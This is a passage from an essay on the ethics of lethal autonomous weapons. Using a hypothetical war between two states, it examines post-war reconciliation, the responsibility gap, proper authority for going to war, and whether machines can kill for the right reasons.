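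Expiry and automatic shutdown can therefore stop an attack without a person intervening at that moment, because someone decided earlier when stopping would be acceptable, probably without knowing about State A's offer. They do not determine whether State D should accept two thirds of the province. A weapon may also stop when the war ought to continue, or keep attacking for hours after the two governments have made peace.

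Human soldiers can be difficult to recall too. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed reports of Japan's surrender as enemy tricks and kept fighting until 1974, when his former commander flew out to relieve him of duty. A machine whose orders expired after 24 hours would have stopped in 1945. If State D gave its force such orders, an officer would have to renew them every day for the attacks to continue. State D could then reconsider each day, provided the officer knew about the offer and had the authority to refuse renewal.

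## Can a just peace follow a war fought by machines?

Suppose State D's weapons stop when they should and State A's troops leave the land it has offered. The two governments still have to make a peace that lasts. In *A Jus Post Bellum Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a master's thesis from the University of York, Arnott (2017) asks whether they would find that harder because machines did the fighting. He grants that autonomous weapons might behave at least as well as soldiers, but he worries that machines cannot help make peace in some of the ways soldiers do, both during a war and after it.

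### Terms and relations

Brian Orend's *Justice after War* (2002) is one of the best-known accounts of what *jus post bellum* requires. ERLC, the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, credits Orend with seven principles, which would apply to State D's war roughly as follows.

| Orend's principle | What it asks for after State D's war |
|---|---|
| Proportionality and publicity | A measured settlement that the governments make public |
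| Rights vindication | The return of the province and a secure border |
| Discrimination | Terms that treat State A's leaders, soldiers and civilians differently |
| Punishment of leaders | Fair trials for those who ordered the seizure |
| Punishment of soldiers | Trials for war crimes on both sides |
| Compensation | Payment by State A, within what its people can afford |
| Rehabilitation | Reform of State A's institutions, if they need it |

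State D could dictate several of these terms if it won decisively. A defeated government can give up a province or agree to pay a fixed sum even if its people still hate the victor. Trials are harder to dictate, because they need defendants, witnesses and a court whose verdicts people believe. Rehabilitation takes years of cooperation from State A's officials and citizens.

Philosophers disagree about how much a victor owes. On the minimalist view described in Alex Bellamy's *The Responsibilities of Victory* (2008), a state may fight only until it has vindicated its rights. Maximalists think the victor must also help rebuild. Arnott criticizes both camps for concentrating on institutions and neglecting what the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker calls moral repair, which means restoring relations between wrongdoers and their victims.

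Arnott connects moral repair to weapons through the "dependence approach", under which the justice of a war depends partly on the peace that follows, so the means of fighting must help to bring that peace about. James Pattison, a political theorist, objects that the approach would condemn wars that seem just, and that a government cannot know beforehand how the peace will turn out. Arnott replies that a government must intend peace and act accordingly, and that events outside its control do not make its earlier conduct unjust. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case against the weapons. If State D sincerely aims at peace and its machines make some parts of peacemaking harder and others easier, the dependence approach does not rule out the machines.

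The argument also depends on how good a peace has to be. Siri Gloppen, a political scientist whom Arnott cites, describes a range of outcomes. At the lower end, former enemies merely stop killing each other. In the middle, they disagree but respect each other as equals, and at the upper end they share a vision of the future. A settlement that State A and State D can accept might fall near the lower end, where forgiveness matters much less.

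### What soldiers do for peace while they fight

Arnott thinks people who have experienced war become less eager for it. In 1919, more than 100,000 people met in Berlin under the slogan "War Never Again", and in 1933 the Oxford Union voted against fighting for king and country. He also thinks the experience of war led to reforms such as the League of Nations and the Geneva Conventions. If State D loses only machines, its people may not become less eager for war or seek such reforms.

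But another world war began twenty years after the first. Arnott also cites research finding that only 10 per cent of Second World War veterans opposed the Gulf War, compared with more than 20 per cent of people who had not fought. He replies that experience teaches people to reject unnecessary wars and to recognise necessary ones. That makes his claim almost impossible to test, since veterans would confirm it whether they supported a war or opposed it. In State D's case, the lesson would still reach the people who need it, because State A started the war and its soldiers would experience much of the fighting.

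Experience may also restrain people from doing harm. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 65 per cent of participants gave what they believed were the strongest electric shocks to someone in another room. This fell to 40 per cent when the victim was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when participants had to hold the victim's hand against a metal plate. Arnott takes the drop as a sign that closeness limits violence, though nearly a third of participants still carried on while touching the person they thought they were hurting. A machine that kept to its limits would not need this kind of restraint.

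Soldiers who meet the enemy may also come to see him as someone like themselves. In the First World War, a soldier named Cecil Cox could not bring himself to shoot a young German and lowered his gun. The German did the same, and Cox gave him his rations. Men from both sides exchanged gifts during the Christmas truce of 1914, and veterans of the battle of El Alamein later held a reunion with their former enemies. Samuel Stouffer, an American sociologist, found that soldiers who had never been in combat hated the enemy more than those who had.

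Marcus Schulzke, who supervised the thesis, points out that modern soldiers usually attack from a distance and try to stay hidden, so they have little chance to feel this way. Arnott largely accepts this but says that soldiers still meet civilians. State D would therefore lose few such encounters by replacing its artillery crews with machines, but it might lose many by replacing infantry who patrol villages.

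Arnott thinks mercy is the only virtue expected of soldiers that a machine cannot have. He values courage and loyalty for the conduct they produce, which a well-designed weapon might match. But mercy benefits the enemy and, in his view, has to come from compassion. He describes soldiers in the First World War aiming at a German who was carrying a ladder to a wounded comrade. Their officer told them not to fire, and both Germans got away. Mercy can also have effects much later. German prisoners in the Second World War often said that veterans of the First World War had advised them to surrender to the first Americans they saw.

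By his own standard, though, the wounded man's survival should matter most. State D could forbid its machines to attack anyone rescuing the wounded, and machines that never broke this rule might save more people than officers' good instincts would. The rule would fail in situations nobody had foreseen, where a compassionate soldier might still hold fire. State A's soldiers might also feel less grateful to a rule than to a man, but there is no good evidence either way.

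In a chapter of Demont-Biaggi's *The Nature of Peace and the Morality of Armed Conflict* (2017), the philosopher Bernhard Koch explains why an enemy might care who spares him. Koch does not want armies to give up useful technology to look brave. He cites Aristotle, who disagreed with people who thought a courageous city should do without walls and saw no virtue in refusing sensible protection. But armed drones differ from walls because they kill people rather than just keep attackers out.

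Koch argues that the way someone fights communicates an attitude. Soldiers who accept some risk to protect civilians, or to avoid using excessive force against their opponents, can earn those opponents' respect, which may help the two sides reconcile. Using remote-controlled weapons suggests that a side does not think its goals are worth a life. Koch writes mainly about armed drones, but his point would presumably apply even more to weapons without operators.

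This can plausibly happen between enemies, but Koch gives no evidence of how often it does. He presents it as the best case and warns that using force is much more likely to harden a conflict. He also assumes that moral beings can recognise each other as such. In a note he calls this assumption central to his case, but he does not explain it. His message of withdrawal resembles the insult that Roff expects machines to convey, and the interviews from Pakistan gave that idea only mixed support.

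Remote control might preserve more of what these two writers value than full autonomy would. Drone operators may watch a man for days before they kill him, and then see what the missile did. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported in 2014 that about 4 per cent of the American drone operators they surveyed had severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, so war can still harm people who fight it from a screen. An army could also design its systems so that operators, and the politicians who send them, cannot avoid seeing the results.

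### Who answers for the dead

Even an accurate force will sometimes kill people it should have spared. Suppose one of State D's machines kills eleven people at a funeral in the province. Arnott uses the philosopher Charles Griswold's account of forgiveness, in which a wrongdoer has to accept responsibility, express regret, understand the harm and commit to changing, and the victims have to recognise a common humanity in the wrongdoer. None of this is possible with a machine. Reconciliation is less intimate, because courts and mediators can help, but it still requires somebody to acknowledge the wrong and be held accountable. Truth telling requires an account of what happened and an acknowledgement that it was wrong. Arnott accepts that a machine's video might give the families a better account than a soldier's memory, but they would get no remorse or reasons with it.

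However, nobody expects a landmine to apologise, and the families could instead direct their demands at the officer who sent the weapon, or at State D. Arnott thinks it would be unfair to direct them at the officer because she did not control what the machine did, and compares her to the parent of a grown-up child.

His view has some support from the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make such choices, its commander could not have predicted this one, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that no one could fairly be held responsible. After State D's war, prosecutors might then have nobody to charge over the funeral, and a truth commission would have nobody to ask why it happened.

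The usual reply is that commanders and states remain answerable. In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a guiding principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. A court could try State D's officer if she sent the weapon to a place where she should have expected it to kill mourners. Her offence would be the decision to send it, which she could explain and regret. If she took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, but that is also true when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake. Either way, State D can owe the families compensation and an explanation, because a state's obligations do not depend on finding a guilty individual.

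This reply deals with most of the difficulty. The gap affects Orend's principle on punishing soldiers, mainly when a machine did something terrible that nobody could have expected. It affects compensation and truth telling much less. The comparison with parents is also poor, because parents do not send their adult children out to kill, whereas on Arnott's own definition a person decides an autonomous weapon's broad mission.

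Human control of a weapon does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for the people it kills. In July 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States expressed regret and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it never admitted liability, and no member of the crew stood trial. The families could have expected a similar outcome if software had fired the missiles.

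People who took no part in a wrong can also help states repair their relations. In 1970 the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, knelt at the memorial to the Warsaw Ghetto uprising. He had fled the Nazis as a young man and took no part in their crimes, but the gesture became a lasting symbol of reconciliation with Poland. Arnott holds that a group can forgive only if its present members suffered the wrong, and can be forgiven only if its present members did it. That may be true of forgiveness in the strict sense, but if so, countries can repair their relations without it.

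Laos is a closer parallel to autonomous weapons. American cluster bombs dropped there between 1964 and 1973 went on killing people for decades, without anyone choosing each death. In 2016 President Obama said the United States had a moral obligation to help Laos heal, and promised $90 million over three years to clear unexploded bombs. The help was late and he did not apologise, but the partial repair was between two countries.

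Arnott discusses *sulh*, a custom found in Iraq that shows both the use and the limits of acting for someone else. The offender goes into hiding while a respected sheikh negotiates a payment to the victim's family. Once they agree, nobody may take revenge. Arnott argues that this is not real reconciliation, since it leaves out the wrongdoer and forbids revenge without healing anyone's feelings. For two neighbouring states, though, an end to revenge would be a considerable achievement. H. R. McMaster, an American colonel in Iraq, won local leaders' respect by behaving as a responsible sheikh would. But field notes from 2008 record an Iraqi view that people who accepted compensation from a foreign government would still be its enemies, because there could be no *sulh* for its actions.

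The best evidence that the wrongdoer's presence matters comes from Sierra Leone. Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi studied 200 villages after the civil war there, some of which had been chosen at random to hold reconciliation forums. Victims described what had happened to them, and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. They reported in 2016 that people in the villages that held forums became more forgiving and more involved in community life, but also suffered more depression, anxiety and trauma.

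No machine could have taken the perpetrators' place at those meetings. But the people who attended had to go on living in the same villages, whereas most of State A's and State D's soldiers will go home. *War and Reconciliation* (2003), by William Long and Peter Brecke, suggests that this difference matters. Arnott reports that they linked peace to a process of acknowledgement and forgiveness in seven of the ten civil conflicts they examined. Between states, reconciliation depended more on governments making voluntary offers that required sacrifice and could not be taken back. State D's government could make such an offer whether it had fought with soldiers or machines. Inside the province, the people who most need to meet may be residents who informed on each other while State A was in charge.

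### Durable peace after distant killing

Japan's reconciliation with the United States after the Second World War suggests that peace does not depend heavily on soldiers recognising each other's humanity. American incendiary bombs killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, and the two atomic bombs killed at least as many that August. The bomber crews never met the people they killed, yet the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1951 and have been allies ever since.

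Americans and Japanese came to trust each other without agreeing about the bombing of Japan. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 75 per cent of Japanese trusted the United States and 68 per cent of Americans trusted Japan, but 56 per cent of Americans thought the atomic bombings had been justified, compared with 14 per cent of Japanese. No American stood trial for the bombing, and Obama did not apologise when he visited Hiroshima in 2016. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist, concluded in *Sorry States* (2008) that denying past violence damages relations between countries, but that they can reconcile with little or no apology.

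Many other factors help explain the peace with Japan. The United States occupied the country for nearly seven years, initially with hundreds of thousands of troops. It kept the emperor on his throne, brought in food, redistributed farmland and left Japanese officials to carry out most of the reforms. The Cold War then gave both governments a strong reason to cooperate, and access to American markets helped Japan grow rich. The ground war can hardly explain the peace, because the fighting on the Pacific islands was merciless and produced few prisoners.

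Japan is therefore good evidence against the claim that a durable peace needs decent relations between soldiers during the war. The occupation fits Arnott's view better, since it brought large numbers of Americans and Japanese into daily contact. Nobody can say whether the peace would have lasted if machines had occupied Japan.

The peace after the Kosovo war has been less friendly. Serbia has not fought NATO since 1999, although the resentment has lasted. NATO sent about 50,000 soldiers into Kosovo when the bombing ended, and several thousand were still there twenty-five years later. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of distance from those of defeat, money and strategic interest, but neither suggests that killing from a distance makes peace impossible.

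### Fewer wrongs and fuller records

Arnott concedes that if machines committed fewer wrongs than soldiers, there would be less to repair, and he stops short of concluding that the weapons are impermissible. The My Lai massacre illustrates both this possible benefit and what could be lost by replacing soldiers with machines. In March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam. The army concealed the killings for more than a year, and a court convicted only one man. But a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers and got them out. Thirty years later he went back and met survivors. A force of machines would have had no one like Thompson to intervene or to meet survivors later, though if it had obeyed the law there would have been no massacre.

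Machines could also record every attack they made. Families could learn when a relative died and what the weapon had detected, and State D could disprove false accusations. But a state can keep such records secret. In July 2007, a camera on an American helicopter filmed the attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Reuters asked for the footage but did not get it, and the public saw it only when WikiLeaks published it in 2010. State D would have the same control over its machines' records unless the settlement required it to give copies to an independent body.

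A record may also show what a machine did without explaining why. Arnott cites Matthias's argument that people cannot find the reasons for a decision by looking inside a learning network. Researchers have become better at examining such networks since 2004. But the families may care less about how the machine classified a funeral procession than about why State D had sent an armed machine there, a question people can answer.

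Money can also help. In *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020), Daniel Silverman found that American payments to Iraqi civilians harmed by military operations reduced later insurgent violence. If State D wants to find the right families, a complete record would make it easier to do so quickly.

### Occupation and rebuilding without people

After the fighting, somebody has to keep order. James Quinlivan, an American defence analyst, noted in 1995 that Britain had used about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that rate, a province of two million people would need 40,000. Machines could do much of this work, such as guarding depots, watching roads, clearing mines and delivering supplies to places that are still dangerous.

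Policing is harder, partly because the rules are different. In war, State D's machines may attack enemy soldiers on sight. Police should normally arrest a suspect, and may use lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life. A force that had fought lawfully for three months would need different instructions the day after the settlement, and residents would have to believe it had received them.

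Police also depend on people giving them information and accepting their decisions. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler used surveys of Chicago residents to show that people are more likely to obey when they think the authorities are legitimate and treat them fairly. Being heard is part of fair treatment. Some residents of the province might prefer an impartial machine to a corrupt or vengeful officer, particularly if the officer came from the other side. But the machine may be unable to change a bad rule when a resident complains about it.

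Rebuilding consists largely of deciding who gets what, such as which of two families owns a house, whether a teacher who worked under State A may keep her job, and which town gets its power station back first. People often decide such things badly. In May 2003 the American authorities in Iraq dissolved the Iraqi army, which put hundreds of thousands of trained soldiers out of work and contributed to an insurgency. Software might have predicted the danger, but it could not have given Iraqis a share in the decision, which they also lacked under the Americans.

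If State D occupied part of State A's territory, it would have legal duties too. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupier to restore public order while respecting local laws as far as it can, and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 adds duties concerning food, medical care and schooling. Machines can deliver flour and vaccines, but State D would still need people to negotiate with mayors, reopen courts and eventually hand over power.

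If a province stays quiet only because armed machines patrol its streets, its inhabitants do not have a settlement they can accept, and the quiet may end when the machines leave. State D could keep most of its machines on the border and send judges, police officers and engineers into the towns. Some of these people might be killed, so a state that kept its soldiers out of danger during the war could still have to risk its people's lives afterwards.

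## If machines secured the right outcome, would the war still need a human decision to be just?

State D's machines might kill only people they may lawfully kill, stop in time and leave a border that both countries respect for fifty years. Some philosophers think such a war could still be unjust, either because nobody decided to fight it or because a machine cannot kill for a good reason.

### A war that nobody chose

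Phillips uses an ideal counter-terrorism case to test whether the missing human decision matters. In it, a system stops a real threat from an armed group abroad before anyone can respond. No human analyst could have processed the data in time to find the threat. The rest of the army arrives after the fighting to take charge of the prisoners and set up a local, perhaps temporary, occupation so that it can deal with later threats with less loss of life. Phillips admits that events are very unlikely to go so smoothly, but he asks whether anything would be wrong in principle if they did.

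Phillips then asks, "Who went to war here?" The government that switched the system on did not know about the group, the threat or the attack, so it is hard to say that the attack expressed the state's intentions. Benbaji (2015), in *Legitimate Authority in War*, traces the requirement of proper authority to Augustine, Aquinas and Pufendorf, and states it as "the right of initiating war in a state lies with the sovereign". A weapon is not a sovereign, and Phillips concludes that a war it begins without the will of the state is unjust.

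He also worries that such an attack might not count in law as an armed conflict, so that the people caught up in it would lose the protection of the laws of war. This worry seems less serious than he suggests. The Geneva Conventions apply to fighting between states even if one of them does not recognise a state of war. For fighting with armed groups, lawyers ask how organised the group is and how intense the violence is, and neither depends on who ordered the fighting. A short raid might fall below the threshold, but human rights law, which permits less killing, would then normally apply.

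### The right to refuse a war

Benbaji divides proper authority into requirements tied to different groups. If a state fights in the name of a political society, that society is entitled to veto the war. If it fights to secure a good for some larger group, the members of that group, whom he calls the beneficiaries, are also entitled to veto it. A further requirement protects those who bear the war's burdens. In State D's war, the political society is State D's citizens, the main beneficiaries are the inhabitants of the province, and the burdens fall on soldiers, taxpayers and anyone who lives near the fighting.

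Phillips uses the vetoes of the political society and the beneficiaries. In his example, the Gulf War of 1991, the American government fought in the name of the American people and for the benefit of the people of Kuwait. If Americans had thought the war unjust, that would have suggested their government was fighting for private ends. If Kuwaitis had objected, that would have been a good sign that the war was a mistake, because they were better placed than Americans to judge what liberation was worth to them. In State D's case, the province's inhabitants might prefer living under State A to seeing their towns destroyed, and State D would need to know this before it fought.

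Vetoes of this kind have prevented military action. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion that would have prepared the way for strikes on Syria, and the prime minister dropped the plan. In the counter-terrorism case nobody could have held such a vote, because the attack was under way before anyone knew of it.

An objection from citizens or beneficiaries suggests that a war lacks a just cause, so wars that survive their vetoes are more likely to be just. But the vetoes' value as evidence cannot explain what is wrong with the ideal case. Phillips stipulates that the threat in that case is real and the force necessary, so everyone already knows that the war is just and needs no further evidence.

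The evidence matters much more to a government deciding whether to switch the system on, since it cannot know that every case will be ideal. Suppose the system would start ten small wars over its lifetime, nine of them just. Citizens with a veto would stop the unjust war, but through delay or timidity they would also block two of the just ones. As a safeguard alone, the veto is worth keeping if the unjust war would do more harm than leaving those two threats unanswered. Whether it is worth keeping therefore depends on how reliable the system is and how well citizens spot its mistakes, and the government cannot learn either from a single successful case.

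Human authority also has a poor record. Phillips finds it hard to imagine that a sufficiently competent machine, free of human influence, would have started the Iraq War. The American Congress could have refused to authorise that war, but approved it in October 2002. However, Phillips's claim depends greatly on what counts as "sufficiently competent". The public case for the war relied heavily on false intelligence about Iraqi weapons, and a machine given the same reports might have believed them.

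Benbaji's chapter, *Legitimate Authority in War*, also offers a justification for the requirement that does not depend on results. According to its abstract, breaching the requirement "compromises the ideal of fair political participation". Citizens have a claim to take part in deciding whether their country will kill in their name, much as they would have a claim to vote even if a computer could pick better governments. That participation is missing from the ideal case, because the people of the state that owned the machines had no say in the war.

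But the people with this complaint are the ones the war protected. Members of the armed group were about to kill innocent people, so they can hardly object that a foreign parliament did not vote before the machines stopped them. A war can therefore wrong the citizens of the state that fights it without wronging its targets. Some philosophers would call such a war unjust, and others would say the war was just but the state governed itself badly. Either way, a good outcome does not remove the citizens' complaint.

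### Permission given in advance

A defender of the weapons can answer that the state authorised them when it switched them on. States already give soldiers this kind of advance permission. After the confusion of the German invasion in 1940, Norway adopted a directive in 1949 that tells its officers to resist an armed attack without waiting for orders. An officer who opens fire on an invader under it acts with the state's authority, even if the cabinet has not met. If State D gave its border force similar instructions and State A's columns then crossed the border, it would be odd to say that State D had not chosen to resist.

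The reply is convincing for cases like this because the permission is specific. Norwegians know what kind of war they have approved, what would start it and what it would be for. In Phillips's case, however, the system chooses the enemy, the reason and the time. A parliament that switches it on has approved a policy of fighting whomever the system selects, so its citizens can object to the policy but not to any particular war. The people who live where the fighting will happen have even less opportunity to object, since nobody yet knows who they are.

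Permission can also become outdated. If State D's parliament approves the system this year, voters may in five years elect a government that would never have approved it. Under the Norwegian directive, people can still reconsider when the moment comes. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell, whose argument MacIntosh discusses, makes a similar point about single attacks. The last chance to reconsider an attack is just before the weapon kills, and she thinks that leaving that moment to a machine abdicates responsibility for the killing. The last chance to reconsider a war is just before the fighting starts, and in the ideal case the system has already acted by then. If the system gave a day's notice and the government could call off its action, much of the objection would disappear.

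Phillips notes some legal support for authority given in advance. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, completed articles on when a state is responsible for what others do. These articles treat the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own, and an organ can be any person or entity with that status under the state's law. Other articles cover organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and people who carry out public functions when the official authorities are absent. State D would therefore find it hard to deny responsibility for a war that its machines began.

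However, the rules hold a state responsible even when its officers disobey it, so legal responsibility cannot establish proper authority. In September 1931 officers of a Japanese army in Manchuria blew up a short stretch of railway, blamed the Chinese and began to seize the region, although the cabinet in Tokyo wanted to keep the fighting from spreading. Under today's rules, Japan would be responsible for what those officers did, even though its cabinet had not decided on the war. Legal responsibility settles which state must answer for a war and pay for the damage, not whether anyone with authority chose it.

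Phillips gives a different answer: the weapons' defenders cannot rely on the state's permission because they do not want the weapons to carry out the state's will. He has in mind MacIntosh (2016). *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* argues that the values behind the rule of law require machines to administer it. A war fought on that basis would be in the name of justice and not of any nation. Phillips's answer works against MacIntosh but not against defenders with more modest aims. A parliament might authorise machines to enforce the law because its citizens want it enforced, and the machines would then serve both the state's will and the law.

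### Whether a just war needs an authority at all

Another way to defend the ideal case is to drop the requirement of proper authority entirely. The philosopher Cécile Fabre argued in 2008 that just war theory should do this. She held that a war that meets the other conditions does not become unjust because the wrong body waged it. She rejects the requirement again in her book *Cosmopolitan War*. Phillips sees that her view would remove his objection, since he stipulates that the machines' war meets the other conditions.

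Fabre's view is easiest to accept where people have no state to defend them. In April 1943, Jewish fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto fought German forces who had come to deport the last inhabitants to their deaths. The fighters did not represent a recognised government, but it would be absurd to call their resistance unjust for that reason. The requirement of legitimate authority made more sense in the medieval world that produced it. Parry (2017), in *Legitimate authority and the ethics of war*, explains that medieval writers lived among many overlapping political bodies and urgently needed to know which had the right to make war.

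The ghetto fighters lacked a state's authority, but they decided to fight, and they were defending themselves and their neighbours. Their case therefore counts against the idea that only states may start just wars, but it does not show whether a war can be just when nobody decides on it. Someone who defends a stranger normally has to take account of what the stranger wants. If the inhabitants of State D's province would rather negotiate than have a war fought in their streets, their wishes matter whether the would-be rescuer is a government, a militia or a machine.

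Parry thinks that scepticism about authority may be too quick. He finds at least two distinct moral claims in the authority criterion that need separate assessment, and he looks for ways to defend a qualified version of it even if the morality of war reduces to that of individual self-defence. The wishes of citizens and beneficiaries seem a promising basis for such a defence. This defence would not give states a monopoly on just war, but it would count against a system that starts wars without consulting anyone.

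Phillips thinks these systems cannot satisfy the present principle of proper authority, but he leaves open whether people should restrict the weapons or revise the principle. He also points out that the principle supports existing institutions. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence, and the Council would lose its purpose if machines could bypass it.

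### Killing for the right reasons

When State D's cabinet votes for war and then sends in its machines, it meets the requirement of proper authority, but there may still be an objection to the killing. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) argues that whoever decides matters of life and death must do so for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for any reasons. This objection would stand even if the machine's choices were always as good as a person's. It would also stand if moral judgement could be reduced to rules for a machine to follow, which the paper argues is impossible.

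Purves and colleagues imagine two soldiers who fight in a just war and obey every rule. One is a racist who kills lawful targets because he hates their race. The other is a sociopath who joined up because he likes following orders. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he never sees harm to someone as a reason against an act. If it seems wrong to send either man, the deaths cannot explain why, because better soldiers would have killed the same people. Purves and colleagues infer that the men's reasons for killing must explain it. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it kills the people it should, but nothing about the killing matters to it.

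The argument has three steps:

1. Whatever decides whom to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill but cannot act for reasons.
3. There is therefore a moral objection to letting it decide.

Purves and colleagues allow that other considerations might outweigh the objection, for instance if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. An autonomous landmine, unlike an ordinary one, might spare a child. Yet on their account, only the autonomous mine is open to the objection about reasons, because only it chooses whom to kill. They accept this odd result but add that the autonomous mine's ability to spare civilians would make it morally better in that respect.

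Several philosophers reject the argument. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls it unsound even for fully developed weapons that decide as well as people do. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), also thinks it flawed and sees nothing wrong with such weapons in principle. On his account, such a weapon is better understood as the product of many people's choices than as an independent agent. That would undermine the second step, because people, who can act for reasons, would be making the decisions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to make moral distinctions and respond properly when people blame them. But a robot might do both without acting for moral reasons, so this would not by itself answer the objection.

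The example of the sociopath may also be less reliable than it looks. In real life, a man who is indifferent to suffering is dangerous, and readers may go on distrusting him even after being told that he never breaks a rule. His presence also wouldn't normally make a war unjust. If State D discovered after the war that one of its best gunners had been a sociopath, it would have reason to review its recruiting but not to hand back the province. Purves and colleagues reply that tolerating the few sociopaths an army fails to detect is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them. The reply is fair, but it is an objection to how a state fights, and a state can fight a just war in a way that is open to criticism.

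### Compared with real soldiers

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, answers that armies do not consist of ideal soldiers. Regular troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but some will act out of hatred or revenge, which a weapon cannot do. He thinks sending the weapon is morally preferable. Only ideal troops would be better in this respect, and even then the lives saved by the weapons might outweigh that advantage.

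His conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose that 85 of every 100 soldiers kill for the right reasons, ten for no moral reason and five out of hatred. A killing for the right reasons counts as zero, a killing for no reason as −1 and a hateful killing as −*w*. If each soldier kills once, the soldiers score −(10 + 5*w*), while a hundred machines that each kill once, for no reason, score −100. The machines do better only if *w* is greater than 18, meaning a hateful killing is more than 18 times as bad as a killing for no reason. But if killing for no reason is not a defect, the machines score zero and do better whenever any soldier kills out of hatred.

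The figures are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Purves and colleagues think killing for no reason is objectionable in itself, which is why they need the example of the sociopath as well as the racist. For someone who shares their reaction to the sociopath, Young's comparison favours machines only if killing from hatred is much worse than killing for no reason, or very common.

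Evidence about real soldiers' motives gives Young's argument some support. When Samuel Stouffer's team asked American infantrymen in the Second World War what kept them going in combat, only about 5 per cent gave idealistic reasons, and far more mentioned getting the job over with. But a man who fights so that he can go home may still hesitate before he shoots somebody. The sociopath disturbs people because harm to others never gives him pause, and most of those infantrymen were probably not like that.

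*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) makes a related argument against defending the weapons by pointing to human failings. It argues that even if people are far from ideal, the machines' inhumanity matters because they have no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. This is a reason to regret that machines do the killing, but whether it is also a reason to send soldiers instead depends on how many more people would then die. A family in the province might reasonably prefer being spared by an unfeeling machine to being killed by a soldier who felt remorse.

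### A war with no one in it

In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) tries to refute this objection and two of Sparrow's with a single thought experiment. One of Sparrow's objections is that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's crimes. The other, from *Robots and Respect*, is that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons. Here he follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that hostility towards someone must be justified by facts about that person. Sparrow adds that what counts as respect depends partly on what people generally understand by it, and he takes the widespread revulsion at autonomous weapons as a sign that people believe using them is incompatible with respect.

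Madock imagines an ideal war in which every soldier stays at home. The two nations have agreed beforehand to let their machines fight in a zone without civilians, much as duellists once sent champions, and both accept the result. Madock sets aside worries about an unjust war or a tyrannical victor. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. A war without death is morally permissible, so the ideal war is permissible.
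2. The ideal war uses autonomous weapons, which cannot show respect or act for the right reasons.
3. If using such weapons is impermissible for that reason, the ideal war is impermissible.
4. The ideal war cannot be both permissible and impermissible, so the objections must be wrong.

This argument is weaker than it first appears. In the ideal war nobody is a target, so using machines disrespects no enemy soldier. The machines also make no decisions about life and death, which are the decisions for which Purves and colleagues say the right reasons matter. Both they and Sparrow can therefore accept the ideal war and still object to machines that kill people. Purves and colleagues also accept that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection, which the third step does not take into account.

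Madock mostly accepts Sparrow's worry that a responsibility gap would remain, but considers it a small drawback compared with saving countless lives. That is plausible, and it is perhaps the most useful result of the thought experiment. People who care about respect, reasons and responsibility usually care about deaths too, and they have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to avoid failures of this kind. Madock does not recommend using the weapons. He wants critics to look harder for what makes using them wrong, and he allows that his argument might support always having a human decision behind lethal force.

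His ideal war also depends on a human decision, because the nations have to agree to it and accept defeat. Herodotus describes a war of champions between Sparta and Argos in the sixth century BC, over a border district called Thyrea. Each side sent 300 men, and the rest of both armies went home so that nobody would interfere. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives hurried home to announce their victory, but the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead. Both cities claimed to have won, and the full armies then fought a battle with heavy losses. Machines might record the result more accurately, but State A would still have to agree that the result settled who owned the province.

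### Whose intention counts

Right intention traditionally applies to the decision to go to war. Purves and colleagues extend it to each killing within the war, but Dombrovszki (2021) disputes the extension in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He thinks right intention binds politicians and commanders, who decide on the war and give the orders, and he doubts that soldiers need it at all. Armies want weapons with no moral sense because such weapons follow orders precisely, so in his view the resemblance to the sociopath is deliberate.

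This is not acceptable just because armies want it, but his point about who needs the right intention is stronger. Purves and colleagues borrow an example in which someone gives Mary flowers, either to cheer her up or to make her boyfriend jealous. The same flowers are a generous gift in the first case and a spiteful one in the second. But if a courier delivers them, whether the gift is generous depends on the sender's motives, not the courier's. Similarly, if State D's commander orders an attack on forty gun positions so that the garrison will go home, the attack has the purpose she gave it, whether soldiers or machines carry it out.

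The comparison becomes less helpful when the courier chooses the recipient. Someone who gives a courier a van full of flowers and tells him to find deserving people is being generous, but does not intend to cheer up Mary in particular. A commander who tells a force to secure a valley intends to help recover the province, but has no intention concerning the man the force finds behind a wall. People will disagree about whether such a general intention is enough. It is usually thought enough for artillery, where a gunner may fire at map coordinates without knowing who is there, although a person has still chosen the coordinates.

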